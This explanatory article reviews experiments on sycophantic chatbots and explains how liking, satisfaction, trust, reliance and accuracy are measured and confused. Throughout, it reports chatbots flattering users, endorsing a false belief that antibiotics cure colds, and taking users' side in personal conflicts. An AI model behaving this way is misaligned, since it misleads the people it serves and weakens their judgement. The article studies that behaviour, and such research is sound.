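# Liking, Satisfaction, Trust and Reliance in Experiments on Sycophantic Chatbots

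## What liking, satisfaction, trust and reliance mean

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with, validate or flatter the user whether or not this is warranted. Researchers have tested language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) for this tendency since about 2023, and newer experiments study how it affects users. In some experiments, people rate how much they liked the chatbot or how far they trust it. In others, researchers record whether people change an answer after talking to it, or whether their final answer is right. Readers can easily mistake a result on one of these measures for a result on another.

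Suppose a chatbot user with a cold thinks some leftover antibiotics will cure it. They won't, because viruses cause colds and antibiotics act on bacteria. The user asks the chatbot, which says the idea sounds sensible. Pleased, the user clicks thumbs-up and takes the pills. A week later the cold has gone away on its own, and the user has had no reason to suspect that the chatbot was wrong.

### Five measures of one conversation

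Liking is a positive feeling towards the chatbot itself, and researchers usually measure it with ratings of warmth or enjoyment. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss reasoning questions with an adviser and then rate, among other things, how likeable it was.

Satisfaction is a judgement that a response or conversation gave the user what they wanted. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, had people discuss policy topics with a chatbot and then rate how much they agreed with the sentence "Overall, I am satisfied with this conversation." A thumbs-up usually counts as satisfaction too, although users can also give one to express liking or belief that the answer is true.

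Reported trust is what a person says about the chatbot's competence, reliability or integrity. Naveed and Fain measured it with one item, "I trusted the information and reasoning provided by the LLM [large language model]." Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, used a ten-item scale with two parts, and their 2025 preprint lists the items. Performance trust covers whether the chatbot is dependable, capable, consistent and meticulous. Moral trust covers whether it is moral, truthful, considerate and genuine, and has integrity and goodwill. People could plausibly rate a chatbot as considerate because it is nice to them, so a rise in moral trust may be closer to liking than the word "trust" suggests.

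Reliance is behaviour. A person relies on a chatbot when its output changes what they answer, do or leave unchecked. Jones and colleagues had participants answer two-choice questions and state their confidence, then discuss some of the questions with the adviser for up to five minutes and answer again. Participants who switched to the adviser's answer had relied on the adviser. In the antibiotics case, reliance might mean taking the pills, or not ringing a pharmacist first.

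Decision accuracy is how often the person's final answer or action is correct, and measuring it requires an answer key. The user with the cold scores zero, and would have scored zero without the chatbot, which could have corrected them but agreed instead. Judged only by the thumbs-up, the conversation would count as a success.

### Trust as an attitude, reliance as behaviour

The distinction between trust and reliance comes from earlier research on autopilots, factory controllers and other automation. In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See (2004) defined trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals "in a situation characterized by uncertainty and vulnerability". By this definition, someone who can see at a glance that an answer is right, or who loses nothing if it is wrong, has little need for trust. In their account, reliance is what the person actually does,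 which trust "guides, but does not completely determine".

To explain the gap, Lee and See borrowed a sequence from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to action if circumstances allow. Someone may believe that a chatbot has been right about medicine before, feel they can therefore depend on it, intend to follow its advice, and then follow it. Workload, perceived risk, the effort of using the system and the person's confidence in their own ability also affect the intention. Even when someone intends to follow the advice, a lack of time can prevent them from doing so.

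Some researchers place trust one step later in the sequence, as an intention. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman defined it in 1995 as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party. *Trust Us*, an analysis of the two most cited definitions, connects them by explaining the intention as the result of weighing the attitude against perceived risk. The choice of definition affects what a questionnaire should ask, because a person may call a chatbot dependable and still say no when asked whether they would take its advice about a heart condition.

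Jones and colleagues found a wide gap between attitude and behaviour. In their first experiment, one group talked to an AI adviser that argued for the wrong answer in four consecutive conversations, and participants learned the right answer after each one. They rated the adviser's reliability at 2.5 on a 7-point scale, yet adopted its answer to the fifth question 61% of the time. Each participant had been least confident about that question, which fits Lee and See's point about self-confidence, since people who are unsure of their own answer may accept one from a source they consider poor. In a later experiment, the fifth question was one that participants had answered correctly and confidently, and only 21% adopted the answer of an equally bad adviser. The two results are only loosely comparable because the adviser's final advice was always false in the later experiment but sometimes true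 in the first.

People can also trust someone without relying on them. In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, a 2026 study based on interviews and think-aloud sessions, students said they strongly trusted their teaching assistants and instructors but avoided asking them for help because they feared judgement and embarrassment. These self-reports are weaker evidence than a record of whom the students asked. Still, they suggest that an agreeable chatbot could gain users without gaining their trust, by making it less embarrassing to ask for help.

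Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 studies of decisions made with AI help, point out that a person may have little trust in a system and still have to rely on it. An experiment's instructions can also require people to use a system. In a second study by Naveed and Fain, on email writing, participants had to get feedback from the chatbot at least twice before they could submit, so consulting it is not evidence that they trusted it.

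The effort needed to check an answer also matters. *Verification Without Distrust* (2026) contrasts chatbots with older decision-support systems, whose users often could not verify a recommendation when they had to decide. A chatbot user can look the fact up, ask for the reasoning or generate a second response, although asking the same chatbot again is a poor check if it tends to side with the user. Chu and Huang (2026), who test AI models in the role of the trusting party in *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, note that even reliable work may deserve a check when errors would have serious consequences, while checking unreliable work is of little use if the result could not change the decision. A user who leaves an answer unchecked may therefore trust it, or may not care enough about the outcome to check.

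Cheng and colleagues measured intention to return by asking participants how likely they would be to use the model again for similar questions. The experiment did not track whether they came back. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026), which compares a chatbot with a graphical dashboard for industrial tasks, likewise measures "intended reliance" with questions after use. Records of real conversations show what users type next but little of their private beliefs or later decisions, as *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) observes.

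### Calibrated trust, overreliance and underreliance

Trust or reliance is calibrated when it rises and falls with the system's accuracy on the task at hand. Whether more trust is better therefore depends on how well the system performs. Lee and See give examples of too much trust and too little. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty let a faulty navigation system take them off course for 24 hours before the ship ran aground, while operators in paper mills rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them.

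Sorting each piece of advice by whether it was right and whether the person took it gives four outcomes:

| | Person accepts the advice | Person rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** | Appropriate reliance | Underreliance |
| **Advice is wrong** | Overreliance | Appropriate rejection |

The antibiotics user belongs in the bottom left cell. Raees and Papangelis adopt a demanding definition of appropriate reliance in their review, under which a person must be able to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. Someone who accepts everything from a system that is right 95 times in 100 will mostly make good decisions, but is merely complying, and overrelies the other five times. Researchers turn counts from these cells into reliance scores, but their formulas work poorly when the adviser only repeats what the person already thinks. Sycophancy encourages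 another mistake mentioned in the same review, which is placing high trust in a system that "aligns with them" without having properly assessed its advice.

"On the task in hand" is an important part of the definition. Lee and See call trust functionally specific when it tracks what each part of a system can do, rather than the system as a whole. Tests by Naveed and Fain show why a sycophantic system calls for this kind of trust. They built four versions of one chatbot model by changing its standing instructions. On a general-knowledge test in which the user expressed no opinion, all four scored between 53% and 54.4%. On questions about common misconceptions, with a simulated user who kept pressing for a wrong answer, the version told to put accuracy first finished at 81.9% and the most sycophantic version at 8.7%. A person who had tested these two on neutral questions would have found them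 about equally good. Calibrated trust in the sycophantic version would have to drop sharply whenever the user had already voiced an opinion, and people asking for advice seldom keep their opinions out of the conversation.

### Kinds of sycophancy

The user with the antibiotics encountered factual sycophancy, in which a chatbot agrees with a false claim that can be checked. Cheng and colleagues contrast this with social sycophancy, in which it affirms the user's actions, perspectives or self-image, usually where there is no established correct answer. The news site The Decoder describes a case from their study in which someone asked whether it had been all right to hang their rubbish on a tree in a park that had no bins. The top-voted human reply explained that visitors to such a park should take their rubbish home. OpenAI's GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable" and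 said it was unfortunate that there were no bins. Social sycophancy can even involve disagreeing with the user, as when a user writes "I think I did something wrong" and the chatbot replies that they did what was right for them.

The kind of sycophancy limits what an experiment can measure. If the chatbot agrees with a false factual claim, researchers can fill in all four cells of the table. If it takes the user's side in a quarrel between friends, they can record trust, satisfaction and willingness to apologise, but they need a stand-in for the truth before they can call the advice wrong. Cheng and colleagues used the consensus of a Reddit forum whose members vote on who is to blame.

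Agreement, praise and a warm tone are also separate behaviours. To the user with the cold, "yes, antibiotics will help" is agreement, "you obviously know how to look after yourself" is praise, and "poor you, colds are miserable" is warmth. A chatbot could offer sympathy and still advise against antibiotics. In *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) reviewed 70 papers and found that 44 dealt with open agreement with users' errors on checkable matters, while 12 dealt with open praise of the user's abilities, character or work. Most of the 106 experts they surveyed regarded outright flattery and even subtle deference to a user's opinions as sycophantic, but the experts were divided over softened feedback and a comforting tone.

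These ingredients may affect different measures. Ye and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Steve Rathje and co-workers that separated validating language from one-sided facts. Validation mainly raised people's enjoyment and their opinion of the chatbot, whereas one-sided facts mainly made their attitudes more extreme. An experiment that varies everything together cannot separate such effects. Naveed and Fain's most sycophantic chatbot was told to agree and be warm, while their accuracy-first chatbot was told to push back, skip unnecessary praise and keep things short. Naveed and Fain acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the agreement or the manner changed the ratings. Cheng and colleagues varied the two independently in one of their experiments, so that some participants read a warm reply telling them they were in the wrong and others read a neutral, machine-like reply telling them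 they were in the right.

The results also depend on what the agreeing chatbot is compared with. Cheng and colleagues compared a chatbot that endorsed the user's conduct with one that disapproved of it. They had no neutral condition because readers often took neutral replies as quiet approval. If trust is higher in the agreeing group, agreement may have raised it or disapproval may have lowered it. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared an affirming chatbot with a neutral one that set out several perspectives. Two of its studies also included a chatbot that challenged the user.

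The central question about sycophancy is whether agreement raises trust or reliance beyond what the chatbot's accuracy warrants. A higher trust rating does not answer this without a measure of the chatbot's accuracy on the same task. A chatbot that agrees with a user who is right is also right, but if it would have agreed either way, its agreement is not evidence of competence. When the chatbot said "That sounds sensible", the user with the cold learned nothing about how much it knew about antibiotics, so any trust they gained from the reply was unwarranted.

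## How reliance is scored, and why constant agreement defeats the usual scores

In most experiments on reliance, a participant answers a question alone, receives advice, and then answers again. Psychologists call this the judge-adviser system, and the participant is the "judge" because they make the final decision. Psychologists first used it to study how people take advice from one another, and *Advice taking and decision-making* (Bonaccio and Dalal, 2006) reviews that research. Researchers studying AI advice have adopted the procedure. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 asked for an answer before showing the advice.

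*Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization* (Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt, 2015) is a typical example. In its first experiment, 27 students estimated the distance by air between two European capitals and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. They then saw an estimate from an adviser, supposedly an earlier participant who had ranked 7th out of 100, and gave a final estimate and a new confidence rating. Each student did this for 60 pairs of cities.

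Researchers need the first answer because the final one alone doesn't show whether the advice changed it. As *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018) points out, someone whose final estimate is close to the advice may have moved a long way towards it or may have started there and not moved.

### Scores for estimates and choices

For numerical estimates, the usual score is the weight of advice:

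weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

Suppose a student first guesses 1,500 km, the adviser says 1,900 km, and the student settles on 1,600 km. The student has moved 100 km of the 400 km between the first guess and the advice, so the weight is 0.25. A weight of 0 means the estimate did not move, 0.5 means the student split the difference, and 1 means the student adopted the advice. People occasionally overshoot the advice or move away from it. Schultze and colleagues, like many others, set scores above 1 to 1 and scores below 0 to 0.

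When people choose between options, researchers count matches and changes. *Are You Really Sure?* (2024) gives formulas for two common scores:

agreement fraction = final answers that match the advice / all final answers

switch fraction = answers changed to match the advice / first answers that differed from the advice

Both formulas can be calculated without knowing the correct answer, so they suit questions on which nobody can say who is right. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) applied the logic of the switch fraction to such a question. Participants decided whether to approve a budget that experts had recommended, then talked to an assistant that argued the budget was too high. The researchers counted a change from approval to rejection as following the advice. But a switch fraction can't show whether people were wise to switch.

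Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed a pair of scores that can:

relative AI reliance = wrong first answers switched to right advice / all wrong first answers that met right advice

relative self-reliance = right first answers kept despite wrong advice / all right first answers that met wrong advice

A person who could always tell good advice from bad would score 100% on both. To test the scores, Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Each person judged 16 reviews, chosen so that the AI's advice was wrong on half of them. Participants who saw only the AI's verdict had a relative AI reliance of 29.6% and a relative self-reliance of 71.9%. A second group also saw which words had influenced the verdict. Their relative AI reliance was higher, at 38.9%, and their relative self-reliance was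 similar, at 69.5%. Average trust ratings were almost the same in the two groups (4.45 and 4.40 out of 7), so a trust questionnaire alone would not have revealed the difference in behaviour.

People who rarely change their minds will keep most of their right answers whether or not they can recognise wrong advice, so the 71.9% may not be the sign of that ability that Schemmer and colleagues took it for. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), which applies similar scores to advice from language models, divides the rate at which people accept right advice by the rate at which they accept wrong advice, counting only cases where their first answer conflicted with the advice. In the hotel experiment, the averages for the group without explanations give a ratio of 29.6 / 28.1, or about 1.05, which means these participants were nearly as willing to switch to wrong advice as to right advice. Their accuracy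 was 55.5% before the advice and 53.9% after it. With explanations, the ratio was about 1.27.

Researchers have not agreed on how to combine the two sides of appropriate reliance. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) lists studies that report them separately, add them, take their ratio or plot them on two axes.

### How much people rely, and how well they choose

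People can do poorly with an adviser because they follow it too often, too rarely, or on the wrong questions. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) separates these problems, starting from a contradiction in earlier work. People with AI help often do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, which suggests they should have followed the AI more. Yet researchers find that most of their mistakes come from accepting wrong advice, which suggests they should have followed it less.

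Guo and colleagues define a person's reliance level as a conditional probability:

reliance level = Pr(final answer = AI's advice, given that the AI's advice ≠ the person's own answer)

They compare this with how often an ideal decision-maker would follow the AI, given that it knows how often each source is right and makes the best use of everything on the screen. In their terms, a person over-relies by following the AI more often than this ideal. Overreliance usually means accepting wrong advice, but even the ideal decision-maker will sometimes do that.

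Suppose a person and an AI disagree on 100 two-option questions, so exactly one of them is right each time. Fifty questions are about history, and the AI is right on 45 of them. The other 50 are about local geography, and the AI is right on 20 of them and the person on 30. Always following the AI gives the person 65 right answers, the most they can get by sticking to one source. If they follow the AI on history and their own judgement on geography, they get 75. Knowing when to rely on the AI can therefore add 10 right answers.

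Someone who tosses a coin for each question follows the AI about half the time, which is the ideal rate, but gets only about 50 right. Guo and colleagues call the missing 25 answers discrimination loss, because the person relied on the AI the right amount but on the wrong questions. Someone who always follows the AI gets 65 right. The missing 10 answers are reliance loss, because nobody who accepts everything could do better. Guo and colleagues then divide each loss by the 10 answers that good judgement could add, which gives 2.5 for the coin-tosser and 1 for the person who always follows.

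*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) shows that a reliance score can rise without evidence that people have become better at spotting errors. Adding explanations to an AI's advice raised the study's measure of appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points with one form of advice and 3.8 with another. But participants overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without them (40.0%), and the explanations had a similar effect on adherence whether the advice was right or wrong.

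### What happens when the adviser always agrees

In the extreme case of sycophancy, an echoing adviser always repeats the user's own answer. For a numerical estimate, the advice equals the user's initial estimate, so the denominator of the weight-of-advice formula is zero. If the user keeps that estimate, the weight is 0/0, which is undefined. The numbers are equally consistent with the user ignoring the adviser (a weight of 0) and following it completely (a weight of 1).

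Advice that nearly repeats the first estimate also distorts the score. If the first estimate is 1,000 km and the advice is 1,010 km, a final answer of 1,020 km gives a weight of 2, and a final answer of 990 km gives a weight of −1. Small changes, perhaps due only to rounding, produce extreme scores. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) always excludes rounds with a zero denominator, and one of its summaries also excludes rounds in which the advice was less than five units from the first estimate. These exclusions are sensible when the adviser is independent, but with a sycophantic adviser they would discard the rounds in which it agreed with the user.

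The scores for choices depend on disagreement, so they fail when the adviser always repeats the participant's first answer. The switch fraction counts changes only among first answers that differed from the advice, and here there are none. Relative AI reliance applies only when the first answer is wrong and the advice is right, and relative self-reliance only when the first answer is right and the advice is wrong. Neither can happen when the advice and the first answer are the same.

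Guo and colleagues state that their reliance level is undefined when the person and the AI recommend the same thing. Their two losses are also undefined when the AI only repeats the user, because even the best choice between identical answers can't add any right ones, which makes the denominator zero.

Schemmer and colleagues deliberately left out cases of agreement. They reasoned that if the first answer, the advice and the final answer are all the same, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI or on themselves. If both the person and the AI are wrong and the person then finds the right answer, the researchers consider this collaboration more than reliance. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) similarly restricts its measures of appropriate reliance to cases of initial disagreement, because cases without it "do not clearly signal reliance".

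Not every scoring scheme leaves these cases out. Raees and Papangelis describe a traditional scheme that looks only at whether the advice and the final answer were right, and a rarer "dominance" scheme, proposed by Federico Cabitza and colleagues in 2023, that also labels cases of agreement. An echoing adviser can produce only four combinations:

| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Traditional scheme | Dominance scheme | Relative reliance scores |
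|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Beneficial reliance | Left out |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Underreliance | Detrimental underreliance | Left out |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Overreliance | Detrimental reliance | Left out |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Beneficial underreliance | Left out |

The third row describes the antibiotics user. The traditional scheme calls this overreliance, although the user might have taken the pills anyway.

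### A worked example

Suppose someone answers 100 two-option questions and initially gets 60 right. An adviser that echoes the person's answers endorses all 100, and the person keeps them all.

| Score | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement fraction | 100 of 100 final answers match the advice | 100% |
| Overreliance, traditional scheme | 40 of 40 wrong pieces of advice accepted | 100% |
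| Switch fraction | No first answers differed from the advice | No value |
| Relative AI reliance | No wrong answers met right advice | No value |
| Relative self-reliance | No right answers met wrong advice | No value |
| Decision accuracy | 60 of 100 final answers right | 60% |

The person changed no answers, so someone who never read the advice would have produced the same record. The top two rows still suggest that the person obeyed the adviser completely and accepted all of its errors.

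This can distort a comparison between two chatbots. If an independent adviser is right on 80% of the questions, whether or not the user is right, the user and adviser will both be right on about 48 questions and both wrong on about 8, so they will agree on 56. A user who ignores all advice then has an agreement fraction of 56% with the independent adviser and 100% with the echoing one. The traditional overreliance score is 40% with the independent adviser, because the user shares 8 of its 20 errors, and 100% with the echoing one. An experimenter could conclude that sycophancy had greatly increased reliance, even though the users had ignored both advisers.

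The harm depends on what the person would have done without the adviser. Suppose this person would have looked up some of the answers and corrected 20 of the 40 wrong ones, without spoiling any right ones. The final score would then have been 80, so the echoing adviser led to 20 fewer right answers. Another person with the same 60 right answers, who never looks anything up, would have scored 60 either way, so the adviser did no damage to the answers. Yet both people have the same overreliance score, 40 out of 40.

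The echo might also reduce checking without stopping it. If the first person still corrects 5 answers, the harm is 15 missed corrections. Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance would still be undefined, because both leave out wrong answers that the adviser endorsed, whether or not the person corrected them. The missed corrections would show up only in a comparison with similar people who had no echoing adviser.

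Real chatbots sometimes disagree with their users, so the scores can be calculated, but the cases they are based on may be misleading. Suppose a chatbot corrects the user's 10 most obvious mistakes and endorses the other 90 answers, 30 of which are wrong. A user who accepts every correction has a perfect relative AI reliance of 10 out of 10, because the score doesn't count the 30 mistakes the chatbot endorsed.

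### Where the harm could show up

Following an echoing adviser looks the same as keeping one's own answer, so researchers have to look for the adviser's effects elsewhere, such as in people's confidence. In the experiment on European capitals, the closest advice was 5% away from the student's own estimate, and students left their estimates unchanged in about 80% of these cases, which counts as ignoring the advice when reliance is scored by weight of advice. Yet close advice also raised their confidence the most, and the boost was gone when the advice was about 35 to 40% away. Schultze and colleagues found the same pattern when another 31 students estimated the calories in foods. They concluded that people can use advice as confirmation even when they give it zero weight.

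Agreement from an independent adviser is good evidence that the user is right. In the example above, the user and the independent adviser agreed on 56 questions and were right on 48 of them, so their agreement raises the user's chance of being right from 60% to 86%. An echoing adviser agrees whether or not the user is right, so its agreement leaves the chance at 60%. The user sees the same reply in both cases, but should become more confident only if the adviser is independent.

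In the distance experiment, a computer produced the "adviser's" estimates by raising or lowering each student's own estimate by a percentage, so a close match gave the students no information about the true distance. They didn't know this, and their extra confidence was reasonable given what the experimenters had told them about the adviser, even though it was unwarranted. Chatbot users could make the same mistake if they take a sycophantic reply for a second opinion.

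An echoing adviser also gives people no reason to doubt their wrong answers. In *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (2024), participants almost never changed an answer that matched the AI's suggestion. When the AI disagreed and they kept their own answer, their confidence fell. An independent adviser would therefore make people less confident in some of the 40 wrong answers, even if they kept them.

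Researchers can detect false confidence by comparing people's confidence with their accuracy. If average confidence rises from 65% to 80% while accuracy stays at 60%, overconfidence grows from 5 percentage points to 20. Jones and colleagues recorded how far people's confidence moved towards or away from the adviser's position, a measure that still works when the adviser agrees with the person.

Greater confidence may in turn make people less likely to check their answers. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites earlier evidence that people scrutinise an AI's reasoning less when they agree with its conclusion. Checking the AI's reasoning is not quite the same as checking one's own answer, but an adviser that echoes people could plausibly discourage both. Researchers could record searches, opened sources or time spent before the final answer, and compare them with what people do without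 an adviser.

Agreement could also lead people to abandon alternatives. The user with the cold might have half suspected a virus and dropped the idea once the chatbot approved of antibiotics. The user's first and final answers would be the same, so a record of choices would not show the change. Asking people to divide 100 points among the possible answers, before and after the conversation, could reveal it.

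After a chatbot has agreed with someone many times, they may be more willing to accept its advice on a later question where it disagrees. The usual scores work again on that question because the advice differs from the person's own answer. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026), which studied a different problem, when an AI should withhold advice, deliberately created such disagreement by having the AI recommend, on the last two of eight tasks, a good option that the participant had not chosen.

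## Experiments that ask people to rate an agreeable chatbot

Unlike the usual reliance scores, ratings can be used when a chatbot never disagrees with participants. But flattery can improve participants' ratings of the chatbot, the conversation and themselves, even if nobody acts on the chatbot's advice.

### Flattery before chatbots

Fogg and Nass (1997), in *Silicon sycophants*, had 41 people work on a task with a computer that gave each of them sincere praise, flattery, or generic feedback. Those who received flattery knew it did not depend on how well they had done.

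People in the flattery group reported a better mood than those who got generic feedback. They also thought they had done better at the task, and rated both the interaction and the computer more favourably. People who received sincere praise responded much like the flattery group.

Regard for the computer measures liking, and the rating of the interaction measures satisfaction. Mood and self-assessed performance are about the participant. The effects that Fogg and Nass summarise do not include trust in the computer's competence or honesty, or changes in people's decisions.

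Most strangely, the flattered participants thought better of their own work than the generic-feedback group thought of theirs, even though they knew they would have been praised whatever they did. People can evidently respond to praise without believing that it is well informed, so a good rating for a flattering machine doesn't show that its users think it knows what it is talking about.

The experiment had only about 14 people in each group, so it could reliably detect only differences of around one standard deviation or more. Sincere praise and flattery may therefore differ more than the results suggest. The experiment also tested praise for people's performance, which a computer can give without agreeing with their opinions.

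### Taking the user's side in a quarrel

Cheng and colleagues studied agreement about who was to blame in a conflict. They ran three experiments with a total of 2,405 participants, all based in the United States.

In the first experiment, 804 people imagined being the person at fault in one of four dilemmas adapted from the Reddit forum. The researchers had picked dilemmas in which the forum's voters blamed the poster but GPT-4o took the poster's side. Each participant read a reply that either affirmed what they had done or agreed with the voters, in either a warm or a machine-like style. The second experiment repeated this with 801 people, using only the machine-like replies. This time the researchers told some participants that an AI had written the reply and others that a person had.

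In the third experiment, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns. Cheng and colleagues explain in their preprint that they steered people towards ambiguous conflicts, so that opinions could shift, and towards fairly minor ones, to limit distress. The sycophantic version endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial models did. The Decoder describes a chat in which this version defended someone's decision not to invite their sister and praised their efforts to communicate, and another in which the other version called the exclusion of a brother unjustified and urged the user to consider the other person's perspective.

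Participants then answered questions on scales from 1 to 7. The trust items came from a questionnaire designed to measure trust in robots. The table shows the estimated difference, in points, between people who got the sycophantic version and those who got the other one. All the differences were statistically significant.

| Outcome | What it measures | First vignette experiment | Second vignette experiment | Live chat |
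|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the response | Satisfaction | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Performance trust | Reported trust in competence | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Moral trust | Reported trust in integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Likelihood of returning | Intention to use again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |
| Feeling in the right | Judgement of one's own conduct | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair | Intention towards the other person | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |

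The first four rows cover people's opinions of the adviser and their plans to use it. The last two are about the quarrel, and they show that the reply influenced how people saw their own conduct. In each experiment, the effect on how strongly people felt they were in the right was more than twice the effect on either kind of trust. A point on one scale may not equal a point on another, but a reply clearly doesn't need to raise trust much to change people's minds.

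Cheng and colleagues also express these differences as percentage changes in average ratings. In the first experiment, the sycophantic group's average willingness to repair was 1.45 points lower, which they report as a fall of 28% from the other group's average of about 5.2. This doesn't mean that 28% fewer people would make amends. The percentage also depends on how the researchers number the scale. If the options had run from 0 to 6 instead of 1 to 7, the same answers would have given a fall of about 35%. The reported 13% rise in likelihood of returning is likewise a change in an average rating, not in the number of people who came back.

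In the vignettes, the forum's verdict gives some grounds for calling the sycophantic reply wrong, but the live chats had no such verdict. Some people who left those chats feeling more in the right may have been in the right, and some whom the other chatbot criticised may not have deserved it. The live experiment shows that the chatbot's stance moved people's judgement by about a point, but not which group judged better.

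In the vignette procedure, participants also wrote a letter to the other person in the dilemma. In an exploratory analysis, Cheng and colleagues found that 75% of people in the non-sycophantic condition apologised or admitted fault in their letters, compared with 50% in the sycophantic condition. Because writing a letter is behaviour, this is more direct evidence of influence than a rating of willingness to repair. But the participants were role-playing, and apologising had no consequences for them because the other person would never read the letter. The analysis also can't show whether approval discouraged apologies or disapproval prompted them.

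The paper's title says that sycophantic AI "promotes dependence". The evidence is how people, after a single encounter, rated their trust in the chatbot and their likelihood of returning to it. Those ratings can't show whether anyone came to depend on the chatbot in the ordinary sense of the word.

### A label that changed trust but not judgement

In the second vignette experiment, an AI wrote every reply, but the researchers attributed some to a person. Participants who thought a person had written the reply rated its quality 0.64 points higher. Their ratings were also higher for performance trust (by 0.56 points), moral trust (1.09) and likelihood of returning (0.67). But the label had no significant effect on how much participants felt they were in the right or how willing they were to repair the relationship. It also didn't significantly change the effect of sycophancy on either outcome.

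Agreement raised trust, and so did telling people that a human had written the reply. The human label raised moral trust more than agreement did, but only agreement measurably changed people's judgement. Cheng and colleagues found no significant sign that the label widened the gap in how right people felt between those who received approval and those who received criticism. If trust had been responsible for agreement's effect on judgement, the gap should have widened, because people who believed a human had written the reply should have been more strongly influenced by it.

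Participants' judgements do not support the conclusion that labelling replies as AI-written protects readers from sycophancy, although the trust ratings alone might suggest it. Jones and colleagues found a similar gap between ratings and behaviour, with participants often adopting the answers of an adviser they had rated as unreliable.

The experiment could have missed a small effect of the label, and so a modest difference between trusted and less trusted sources. Its estimate of sycophancy's effect on people's sense of being in the right had a margin of error of about a third of a point either way, and an estimate of how the label changes that effect would normally be less precise.

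In another exploratory analysis, Cheng and colleagues found that sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view. This may help to explain the earlier result, because readers who see only their own side of a quarrel may feel more justified whether they think a person or a machine wrote the reply.

Sycophancy had larger effects on both feeling in the right and willingness to repair among people who considered the adviser objective. But the researchers didn't assign people to see the adviser as objective, so people may have called it objective because they found its reply convincing. In written comments, participants often described sycophantic models as "objective", "fair" or "honest".

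In the first vignette experiment, tone, like the label, had no significant effect on judgement. Tone's only significant effect was that sycophancy raised moral trust less when the reply was warm than when it was machine-like. Perhaps a warm reply already seems considerate, so agreement adds less. This would fit the suspicion that moral trust partly measures liking, but the evidence is weak because the confidence interval for the difference nearly included zero.

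### Enjoyment, learning and perceived bias

An experiment that Hall and Hart published in *Computers in Human Behavior* in October 2026 shows that people's ratings of an agreeable chatbot depend on which question they are asked. Lee (2026) describes the experiment in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다*, a Korean article whose title means roughly "It is people who choose the AI that agrees". Each of the 438 participants chose a relationship problem that mattered to them and discussed it with one of three chatbots. One validated the user's thinking, one challenged it, and the third was a popular model with its default behaviour.

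People who talked to the validating chatbot were more drawn to it, enjoyed the conversation more and were more eager to use it again. Those who talked to the challenging chatbot felt they had learned more. They also wrote longer replies and developed their thoughts in more depth, which Hall and Hart took as a sign of greater mental effort.

The first group of results covers liking, satisfaction and intention to return. Participants also said that they had learned more, but this doesn't show that they would do better on a test or handle the relationship better. The length of the replies is a measure of behaviour, but not of reliance. It could also differ because an objection gives people something to answer, while "your feelings are valid" may leave them with little to add. As Lee points out, the experiment did not measure whether people made better decisions.

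Users enjoyed the conversation more with the validating chatbot but said they learned more from the challenging one. A company choosing between the two would therefore make a different choice depending on which rating it used, and neither rating measures which chatbot gave better advice.

The default chatbot had much the same effects as the validating one on attraction, enjoyment and mental effort. An experiment that used an ordinary chatbot as a neutral comparison might therefore find that sycophancy made little difference, because both groups had received validation. Lee gives the direction of the differences but not their size, and they come from a single conversation about one kind of problem. They are a reason to check the comparison chatbot in other experiments, but they do not show how much the choice of comparison matters.

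*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people, using four political topics and four language models. People preferred sycophantic chatbots to disagreeable ones that challenged their beliefs, and they also chose to interact with the sycophantic ones. Although that choice is a behaviour, it shows a preference and doesn't establish whether people go on to believe what the chatbot tells them.

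Brief conversations with the sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while the disagreeable ones had the opposite effect. People enjoyed the validation, but it was the one-sided facts that changed their attitudes. An enjoyment rating could therefore miss an unflattering chatbot that might harden opinions by giving only facts in the user's favour.

Participants also saw the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased. This is close to a measure of trust, because calling an adviser unbiased means vouching for its integrity. Yet both kinds of chatbot presented one-sided facts. Participants were apparently less likely to notice this when the chatbot agreed with them.

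People who talked to sycophantic chatbots became more inclined to see themselves as better than average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. This is stronger evidence of the "overconfidence" in the title than a rise in certainty, because a short conversation with a chatbot that agrees with someone's politics gives them little reason to think they are more intelligent than other people. Political opinions often have no correct answer to check against, and a good argument can also make someone more certain.

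### Liking and wanting over four weeks

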